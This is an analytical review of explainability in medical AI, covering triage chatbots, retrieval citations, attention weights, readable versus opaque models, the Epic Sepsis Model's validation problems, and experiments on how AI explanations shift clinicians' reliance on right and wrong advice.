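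ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergency scenarios. According to Mount Sinai, it often identified dangerous findings in its explanations but still gave reassuring advice. In one asthma scenario, it listed early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting rather than seeking emergency treatment.

The figure for emergencies comes from only four scenarios, which cover two diagnoses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the study's released data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health rated these emergencies too low in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), with 28 of 32 for asthma and 5 of 32 for ketoacidosis. The asthma patient could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler,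 and a clinician who reviewed the material for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that this patient clearly needed an emergency department.

The original study made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried other formats on the same four scenarios with six general-purpose models, but not with ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the models rated urgency too low in 17% of responses. With a patient-style message, the rate was 21% when they had to reply with a letter and 50% when they could reply in prose. The prose replies usually told the patient to seek same-day care and to go to the emergency department if a certain sign appeared, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency.

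In an earlier experiment by the same team, using their own asthma case, prose had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 prose responses but chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 multiple-choice responses. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 25 of 25 and 0 of 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also describe separate work on smaller open models, in which internal features that respond to medical content were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose a letter. A letter and a paragraph from the same model may therefore come from different calculations, and the paragraph may not explain the letter.

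The 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, but the asthma response is still a useful example because a reader could see the fault in it without knowing how the model produced it. The explanation named signs of respiratory failure, and nothing in the reported response justified waiting despite them. A triage nurse would probably notice this, but a frightened patient at home might read only the advice.

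### Cited sources

Many medical chatbots also cite guidelines or journal articles. Some use retrieval, in which the system first splits a library of documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the doctor's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer with links to those passages. A model without retrieval can also write references, but it generates them like any other text, so the cited sources may not exist.

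Retrieval makes it likely that a cited source is real, but does not ensure that it supports the sentence beside it. For the man with chest pain, a model might write that a normal electrocardiogram makes a heart attack unlikely and link to a genuine guideline. The claim would be wrong if the guideline's statement covers only patients who also have normal results on blood tests taken some hours apart.

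Retrieved text can make a model's answer worse. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared models' triage decisions with nurses' decisions for 353 visits to a children's emergency department. Giving GPT-4o passages from the handbook for the urgency scale reduced its disagreement with the nurses from 57% to 48%. With the same handbook, disagreement rose from 52% to 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and from 26% to 66% for a version trained on the hospital's own records. The nurses' decisions are an imperfect standard, since physicians agreed with only 74 of the first 100 they reviewed. But increases this large show that including an authoritative source in the prompt does not guarantee that the model applies it correctly.

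Even a citation that supports its claim may not have influenced the answer. Afolabi and colleagues tested exact quotations, which are a kind of citation, and found that removing the quoted text usually did not change the answer.

If each citation in a product has a 90% chance of supporting its sentence, and errors are independent, the chance that all five citations in an answer support their sentences is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Checking all five at two minutes each would take ten minutes, which is too long for most decisions during a busy shift. A doctor can more realistically open the one source the decision depends on, find the relevant sentence, and check that it applies to patients like hers. The hospital can estimate the overall rate beforehand by having staff check a sample. If 90 of 100 sampled citations support their claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 95%.

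### Why attention patterns are not causes

Some developers look inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. Most language models use a step called attention, in which the model updates its numbers for one token by taking a weighted average of numbers from other tokens:

output = Σ aⱼ × vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from token j and aⱼ is the attention weight on it. The weights add up to one, so software can easily display them as colours over a triage note.

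Aljohani and colleagues examined the attention weights of their retrained triage model. When the model agreed with the nurse, attention was strong on words linked to breathing, pain and age, including the unit "br/min" (breaths per minute). When it disagreed, attention was higher on words such as "management", "home" and the names of medicines. The researchers say that attention weights do not provide causal explanations.

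For example, suppose the word "home" has a weight of 0.7 and the breathing rate "44" has a weight of 0.3, but the information from "home" is 0.1 and the information from "44" is 2.0. Then "home" contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the output and "44" contributes 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60. A display that coloured words by weight would highlight "home", although the breathing rate has more than eight times the effect.

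Real models repeat this step over many layers. In later layers, the numbers stored at "home" may include information that earlier layers copied from "44", so the colour may not show where the information came from. Other parts of the model then transform the result and may cancel it out. Finding out whether "home" affected the urgency level requires an intervention, such as deleting the word and running the model again.

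The difference between right and wrong predictions might still lead to a useful warning if it held up in new patients. But Aljohani and colleagues knew which predictions matched the nurses' decisions when they compared the patterns, and a nurse looking at one patient would not know this. Highlighting "br/min" would not help her much either, because the unit appears beside both normal and abnormal breathing rates.

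### A rationale as an argument to check

Xu and colleagues call written reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did drive the answer, and they accept that decorative reasoning may help a reader check the result. That seems the best argument for showing rationales to clinicians. A doctor can judge a clinical argument without knowing how the model reached its answer, much as a reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author came to believe the theorem.

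The doctor treating the man with chest pain can ask him whether the pain is burning and look at the electrocardiogram herself. She also knows that some patients with heart attacks feel better after an antacid, and that a first electrocardiogram can be normal. She can therefore reject the argument for low urgency on medical grounds, without knowing what determined the model's output. If the model had given only "reflux, low urgency", she would have had less to check. Trials are needed to find out whether physicians actually make such checks.

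This use of a rationale is limited because a doctor can check only the reasons the model gives. Its argument for reflux left out last week's diagnosis, and it might also have left out a family history of heart disease recorded further down the note. She can partly make up for this by forming her own view before reading the model's argument, or by asking it for the strongest evidence against reflux. She will have to check that reply too, but it may include a finding she had overlooked.

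An incident reviewer can treat the stored rationale as good evidence of what the doctor read, but it is weak evidence of why the model gave its answer. Asking the model afterwards why it listed reflux first will not settle this, because the model will generate new text from the new prompt. If the hospital has kept the original prompt and model version, the reviewer can have the case run repeatedly with and without the sentence about last week's visit, and compare how often reflux comes first.

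## Whether readable models or proof of performance should replace post-hoc explanation

Attributions, heat maps and written rationales can all give convincing reasons that did not determine the output. Some researchers conclude that hospitals should not depend on them. They propose that hospitals instead use readable models or ask for evidence that a system works, much as doctors do for drugs.

### A false sense of understanding

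Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make the general objection to post-hoc explanations in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They describe a post-hoc explanation as the work of a second algorithm, which developers fit to the opaque model's predictions rather than to patient outcomes. The opaque model still makes the prediction, and the second algorithm only approximates it. A doctor who reads the second algorithm's reasons gains what they call "ersatz understanding". She feels she understands the prediction better, but she has not learned how the model made it.

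Babic and colleagues expect this to do harm. People tend to turn a short list of reasons into a story, and doctors have a long record of believing in treatments that turned out not to work. They also doubt that explanations help to trace errors. Many systems have several opaque components, so an investigator would have to combine several partial, imperfect explanations.

Babic and colleagues' description applies better to LIME, which fits a second model, than to SHAP, whose shares come from the model's own scores. It does not apply to simply rerunning the model with a changed input. If the software reports that a patient's risk would be 22% with a normal lactate, that figure reveals little about the calculation, but it is the opaque model's own output, not an approximation. Babic and colleagues recommend letting users request outputs for altered inputs, so they object more to reconstructed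 reasons than to probing a model in general.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients. Their article is a Viewpoint, not an experiment, and argues from the ways explanation methods fail. The argument is strongest for a doctor with one patient, who has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is bad. A developer looking for a pattern across thousands of explanations can tolerate some bad ones. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore advise testing models rigorously, both on the developers' own patients and on patients from places or periods the developers did not use (external validation). They caution against making explanation a condition of clinical use.

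### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), who disagree with her, quote the central step of her argument in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor does not know which patients those are.

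The first step of Rudin's argument does not hold for every explanation, because an explanation can leave out most of the calculation and still be true. For example, "The score would fall below the threshold if the lactate were normal" can be true of a model with a million parameters. But the argument does apply to any explanation presented as an account of the model's reasoning as a whole.

Rudin also denies that hospitals have to give up much accuracy to use readable models. When records are made up of meaningful entries, such as age and blood pressure, many quite different models often predict about equally well. She argues that with so many, at least one is likely to be readable.

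### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The standard example in favour of readable models is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s tried to identify pneumonia patients with a low risk of death, whom doctors could treat at home. A neural network did best, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method, which learned rules that people could read from the same kind of records, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors recognised that this pattern reflected the intensive care these patients had received. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

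Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a readable model of the form

log odds of death = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how the risk changes with one input, such as age, and each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve separately. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but the researchers could see which term was responsible and remove or correct it without rebuilding the rest of the model. The model was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with.

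An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this mistake. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go to intensive care, and 15% would die without it. A model that gives them a 5% risk is well calibrated on past records, including records from other hospitals with the same policy. It becomes dangerous only when somebody uses the 5% figure to send these patients home. A trial of the model in use might have revealed the danger, but some patients in the trial would have been sent home and put at risk.

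### Whether readability costs accuracy

The decision trees in Furlan's study of fainting offer a recent example from emergency care. Besides the cause, they predicted adverse events within 30 days. The two published results, 0.5740 for the cause and 0.4343 for adverse events, are easy to misread as 57% and 43% accuracy. They are Matthews correlation coefficients, which take all four cells of an alert table into account:

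MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts. TN is the number of patients without an alert who do not have the condition, and FN is the number without an alert who do. A perfect system scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The imaginary sepsis system described at the start, with 40 true alerts, 95 false ones and 10 missed patients in 1,000, scores 0.45. The coefficient depends partly on how common the condition is, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the trees were useful and far from definitive.

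According to Furlan, physicians could use the tree together with automatically generated clinical reports to assess the quality of the predictions. They could, for example, follow the branches for a patient and object that one relied on a wrong entry. But a physician who can follow every branch may still be unable to follow what the language models added to the training data.

These figures do not show whether a more complex model would have done better on the same patients. An earlier study, *A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department* (Furlan, 2024), predicted outcomes after fainting, starting from XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and is too complex to follow. Combining XGBoost with rules based on medical knowledge raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.81. The combined model was still not readable, but the result counts against the idea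 that adding rules a doctor can understand must make predictions worse.

For vital signs, blood results and medical history, a hospital has good reason to ask a supplier whether it tried a readable model and how much less accurate that model was. The question makes little sense for a CT scan, because nobody has a short formula that turns millions of pixels into a diagnosis of bleeding. Babic and colleagues warn that banning opaque models would mean giving up deep learning and any benefits it brings.

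Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource. Their example is a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. In such cases they would accept a readable model even if it is less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance. They do not discuss triage, but their argument seems to cover it. In a crowded emergency department, a triage score helps decide who sees the doctor first, so it allocates the doctor's time as well as predicting illness.

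A readable rule can still be wrong. The asthma rule was clear, but somebody had to know how hospitals treated asthma to see the problem. Less surprising mistakes are harder to spot. A score that adds a point for fever looks sensible to most nurses, but older patients can have sepsis without a fever, so the score will tend to be too low for them.

### London's comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London defends proof of performance in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to steady mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. They relied on evidence that the drugs helped patients. London argues that medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or mistaken, so a hospital that prefers an explainable system to a more accurate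 one may harm patients for the sake of an explanation that could be wrong.

Cardiology has a good example of a mistaken explanation. Doctors used to give certain drugs after a heart attack because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed a sound reason. But in a trial published in 1991, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

Babic and colleagues use a similar comparison. A physician may know nothing about the trials behind a drug but can rely on it because the FDA approved it and other experts continue to examine it. Yet they point out that the FDA had so far cleared most medical AI, usually without a clinical trial, by a route that requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Doctors therefore had less reason to trust these devices than the comparison suggests, so Babic and colleagues want more trials, at least for some of the riskier devices.

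Another weakness of the comparison with lithium is that the drug is the same in every hospital, while a model depends on which tests staff order, when they order them and how they record the results.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression fitted in a way that keeps the weights small, which is one of the more readable kinds of model, but it was proprietary.

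Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5, and the paper describes this as substantially worse than the developer had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, adds that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study. They disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered the billing codes Epic had used to identify sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

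Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the model warned doctors of anything they had not already noticed, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then scored the model on three sets of predictions, using the hospital's alert threshold.

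| Predictions included | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. About 5% of its alerts were right, roughly what a doctor would achieve by picking patients at random. The problem is usually called label leakage, meaning that the inputs already contain signs of the answer. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". Epic's spokesperson replied that organisations using the model in other settings had published evidence of better patient outcomes. *Patient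 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations in which the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it is harder to read than the first, and each hospital system can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. Before clinicians had acted, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. When the researchers set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by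 the new version had sepsis, about twice the proportion for the old version.

The opaque model outperformed the readable one, but the comparison is a poor test of which type is better because other things changed too. Epic had addressed earlier criticisms of the model's methods, including its use of antibiotics as an input, and all four systems had tuned the new version locally. Any of these changes could account for part of the improvement.

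The same study shows that little of a supplier's evidence transfers from one hospital to another. The score threshold for catching 60% of cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another. The new version also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic recommends disregarding them. Between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, so an emergency doctor would have had no usable prediction for them.

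The result also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham and obtained AUROCs of 0.85, 0.94 and 0.89 under three common definitions. Under the definition the hospital had used in training, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate order. A score of 60 also did not correspond to a 60% risk of sepsis.

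A model that accurately predicts the official onset of sepsis may still warn too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset time that many models learn to predict. People may well recognise sepsis sooner when reading a case description than on a busy shift, but a warning two hours before that onset could still come five hours after a good clinician would have started antibiotics.

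### What explanations would have revealed about Epic's model

If the first version had shown doctors the main influences on each score, a doctor who saw "antibiotic ordered" at the top would have known that the alert partly reflected her own decision. Researchers who collected a few hundred such lists might have suspected label leakage well before 2024. A list of the model's inputs could have raised the same suspicion without any attribution.

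But no number of these lists would have shown the AUROC of 0.63, because calculating it requires knowing which patients turned out to have sepsis. Nor would they have shown that the developers had identified sepsis from billing codes. They would have covered the two-thirds of septic patients who never set off an alert only if somebody had also asked for explanations of low scores. On the whole, the Epic case supports Ghassemi and colleagues, because what hospitals lacked most was an independent test.

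Testing can also mislead when the question is badly chosen. The figures of 0.87 and 0.47 describe the same model at the same hospital. Kamran and colleagues found the difference only because they considered how the model might be using doctors' orders, and even a rough explanation can prompt that kind of thinking.

### The exceptional patient

Validation measures how a system performs across a group, but a doctor must decide about one person. Suppose a 34-year-old runner collapses at the end of a marathon on a hot day. She has a temperature of 39.5°C, a very fast pulse and a high lactate, and a well-tested system estimates her risk of sepsis at 45%. Heat and exertion could account for all three findings. The validation study may have included no runners, and the system has no record of the race.

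Her doctor can think of the race without the software, but he cannot tell from the number alone whether the 45% is based only on her temperature, pulse and lactate or also on something else, such as a urine infection that another clinic recorded last week. If an attribution lists only the first three, he has reason to discount the score, but if it includes the infection, he should look again. This use of attributions is the best reply to those who would rely on validation alone, though it works only if the attribution ranks the inputs correctly for this patient, which Ghassemi and colleagues doubt.

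Researchers can narrow the problem by reporting results for smaller groups. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC of 0.89 covered all patients, most of whom went home from the emergency department and were fairly easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted to hospital, it was 0.75. The second figure is more relevant to an emergency doctor deciding about a sick patient. However, no study will report results for a group as specific as runners who had a urine infection last week.

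Doctors face the same difficulty with drugs, and partial knowledge of how a drug behaves helps them. Nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood, but doctors know that the kidneys remove it. So they can expect it to be riskier for a patient with failing kidneys, even if the trials excluded such patients. London is right that doctors can use lithium without a full explanation, but they would use it less safely if they knew only its average effect.

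### The defence of post-hoc explanation

Hatherley and colleagues base their defence on this kind of partial knowledge, which they call functional understanding. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and an explanation can similarly help a doctor predict how an output would change if the inputs changed. They cite an experiment in which some explanations made people better at such predictions. A doctor who can predict these changes can better decide how much weight to give the output and better describe its role to a patient.

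Defenders of post-hoc explanation also accuse its critics of a double standard. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgements, and their explanations can be biased or encourage overconfidence, yet medicine relies on them. This is true, but it supports post-hoc explanation less than it seems to, because a doctor can question a colleague, may know from experience when that colleague tends to be wrong, and can hold the colleague to what was said. Accepting unreliable human explanations also does not justify adding unreliable automated ones.

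Their third argument is that an explanation can contribute to justification. It cannot prove an output right, but it can be part of a doctor's evidence, together with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty when the reasons given are good but not the real ones. In their example, a manager says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money but is actually worried about his own role, so finding the money would not change his mind. Similarly, if a screen shows lactate as the reason for an alert but the score depended on age, a normal repeat lactate will not clear the alert, and the doctor will have lost time.

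The example suggests a way to test whether post-hoc explanations are useful. A hospital's data team can take several hundred past alerts, replace the input that the explanation ranked first in each with a normal value, and rerun the model. If the score usually falls, doctors have some reason to use the explanations as a guide to the model's behaviour. If it rarely falls, the explanations may be misleading, although related inputs carrying the same information could also keep the score up.

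Neither side claims that explanation can replace testing. Hatherley and colleagues say that post-hoc explanations are no "silver bullet" and want continued monitoring of systems in use. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), a European transplant society's position paper, likewise treats explanation as a tool that needs evaluation and cannot substitute for robust validation. The two sides still disagree about whether a doctor with a well-tested system decides better with an imperfect explanation than with none. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments with both outcomes, including one in which radiologists were more accurate with heat maps and another in which people did worse with explanations than with the output alone.

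## What clinicians do when they are given explanations

Some experiments find that explanations help clinicians, and others find that they do harm. The results differ partly because the experiments measure different things, such as whether clinicians say they trust the AI and whether they follow its advice. An emergency doctor may say she trusts a sepsis alert and then ignore it, or follow one she distrusts.

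### Four outcomes that studies mix

Stated trust is what clinicians say about a system in an interview or questionnaire. Acceptance is how often they follow its advice, or how far their decisions move towards it. Accuracy is how often their final decisions are correct. Appropriate reliance has two measures: how often they follow correct advice and how often they override incorrect advice.

Stated trust is the easiest of these to collect. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked ten clinicians in infectious disease and emergency medicine to rate SHAP and two other methods, for models that predict whether a COVID-19 patient needs a hospital bed. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes an earlier study of sepsis treatment recommendations, in which clinicians rated the AI as more useful, and as giving them more confidence, when it showed the inputs behind a recommendation. A hospital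 can use such ratings to judge whether staff will welcome a display, but not whether it will improve their decisions. Much research never tests explanations on people. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review of 37 studies that applied explanations to images of skin cancer, of which only three measured the effect on people's performance or confidence.

Whether clinicians accept a system's advice is closer to what happens at the bedside. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about short written cases before and after seeing a system's advice, which came alone, with SHAP shares, or with an explanation in clinical terms. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when it came with the clinical explanation, and those who accepted more also tended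 to report more trust and satisfaction. A supplier could reasonably conclude that it should translate its SHAP shares into clinical language, but a hospital first has to find out whether the advice is right.

The imaginary department with 135 sepsis alerts, 40 of them right, shows why. Suppose its doctors act on 60% of alerts, true or false, and a better-worded explanation raises this to 80%. They now treat 32 septic patients instead of 24, and 76 patients without sepsis instead of 57. Acceptance has risen by a third, but only 30% of the patients they treat have sepsis, the same as before. Treating eight more cases of sepsis may well be worth 19 needless courses of antibiotics, but the hospital could have achieved the same result by telling doctors to act on more alerts. An explanation that helped doctors judge the alerts would increase the number of septic patients treated and reduce the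 number of patients treated needlessly.

### When reasons make wrong advice more persuasive

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. They had 257 Chinese medical students in their clinical years each read 15 exam cases and divide 100 percentage points among five medicines according to how likely each was to be the correct choice. The students then saw advice from GPT-4o, with or without written reasons, and could revise their percentages. They earned more the closer their percentages were to the correct answer. GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of the cases in the question bank, and the students on their own got 61.7% of a similar set right.

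The table shows the average percentage that students finally placed on the correct medicine.

| | Without reasons | With reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The net effect depends on how often the AI is right:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = +3.3 points

This agrees with the figure in the paper. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft of the same work by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives different effects in its abstract, +4.3 and −4.6 points, which would produce a net gain of only 1.9 points. But the draft's introduction reports a net gain of 3.2, and its results table has the same 6.3 and 4.9 as the other version, so the abstract is probably wrong.

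The wrong advice itself did more damage than the reasons given for it. Students who had favoured the correct medicine before the AI recommended a wrong one had at first placed about 80% on it. That figure fell by about 44 points, to 35.7%, after the bare advice, and was a further 14 points lower, at 21.3%, with reasons.

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. If the AI is right with probability *m*, and its errors fall equally on the other four medicines, a student who uses only that track record should update as follows:

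new odds = old odds × 4*m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

Suppose a student gives a medicine a 30% chance of being the right choice, and the AI then recommends it. If the AI's accuracy, *m*, is 73.4%, she should raise her estimate to 83%. If she raises it to 93%, she is treating the AI as though it were right 89% of the time. On average, students who were given no reasons for the AI's recommendations behaved as if its accuracy were 83.9% when it was right and 75.8% when it was wrong. For students who were given reasons, the figures were 88.2% and 79.2%.

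Khanna and colleagues describe this excess as over-reliance, which is partly unfair to the students because the formula gives the AI's reasons no weight as evidence. A student who learns from those reasons that a certain drug is the usual first choice after a heart attack is justified in moving further toward the AI's advice than its track record alone would support. The 4.9-point loss when the advice was wrong is better evidence of harm because it does not depend on this calculation.

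Half of the students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, and the rest saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues expected the probabilities to make students more cautious about wrong advice. Instead, adding reasons led to a loss of 6.6 points in this group and 3.1 in the other, where the loss could have been due to chance. They conclude that explanations turn stated uncertainty into false certainty. Yet after wrong advice with reasons, the students who saw probabilities placed more on the correct medicine than the others did (11.6% against 7.3%), perhaps because it was sometimes the AI's second choice. The result is therefore a weak reason to hide probabilities from clinicians.

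People without medical training react in much the same way. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 of them to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
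|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a language model's reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation formats that helped most when the AI's prediction was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written reasons performed best overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. People's preference for the language model's reasons was more noticeable where three dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

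*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that written reasons made people follow advice more often without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. Participants followed correct advice in 74.6% of trials with reasons and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of trials with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that misleading explanations lowered accuracy among 111 novice medical students, while correct ones gave no significant improvement. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 exam questions, and the comparison group had no help from a language model. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the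 effect of the advice they came with.

If reasons add *g* points when the AI is right and cost *h* points when it is wrong, they improve accuracy overall only when the AI is right more often than

*h* ÷ (*g* + *h*)

For Khanna's students, adding reasons improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than 44% of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2). For Xu's lay participants, written reasons added 4.8 points to the benefit of a right prediction and 6.5 to the harm of a wrong one, so the threshold is 58%. The AI in both experiments was above these thresholds, but a sepsis alert that is right 30% of the time is below them. With Khanna's figures, adding reasons to such alerts would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points (0.3 × 6.3 − 0.7 × 4.9 ≈ −1.5).

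Results from an exam on prescribing will not carry over exactly to sepsis. A hospital may also accept many false alarms to catch one more septic patient, which would lower the break-even point. But a persuasive explanation is clearly riskier when it accompanies an alert that is usually false than when it accompanies a diagnosis that is usually right, and many types of emergency alert are usually false.

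### Whether doctors check the reasons

A language model's rationale can serve as an argument to check only if doctors actually check it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) offers the most encouraging evidence that they do. In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short text and one or two scans, typing their answers as free text. A control group of 24 worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output, including its errors, in one of three formats.

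| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | Five diagnoses, each with a short justification | Diagnosis with step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain over radiologists working alone | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

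Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The last row supports this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists who saw little or no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses just as often as those who read the full reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasons also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasons were wrong (94.0%) than when the reasons were right (90.8%). If these radiologists had been checking the reasons closely, the difference should have been reversed.

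The radiologists in the step-by-step group were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those in the plain group. Some of this gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score from 15 right answers out of 20 to 16. That extra right answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still did best. They then kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain format, compared with 77.6% without support, and the step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second check removes the cases where the support made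 the most difference. It also leaves very little data, since only eight of the 20 cases appear to have remained, judging by the percentages. The trial is good evidence that the format of the output matters and that a list of five can discourage doctors from looking beyond it, but much weaker evidence that doctors use written reasons to catch mistakes.

Heat maps have not done better in this respect. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each clinician saw output from a reasonably accurate model in some vignettes and from a deliberately biased model in others. Half received heat maps with the output, according to the University of Michigan. Healthcare Dive reports that the reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by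 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps. The drop was only 2.3 points smaller with them, a difference that could have been due to chance.

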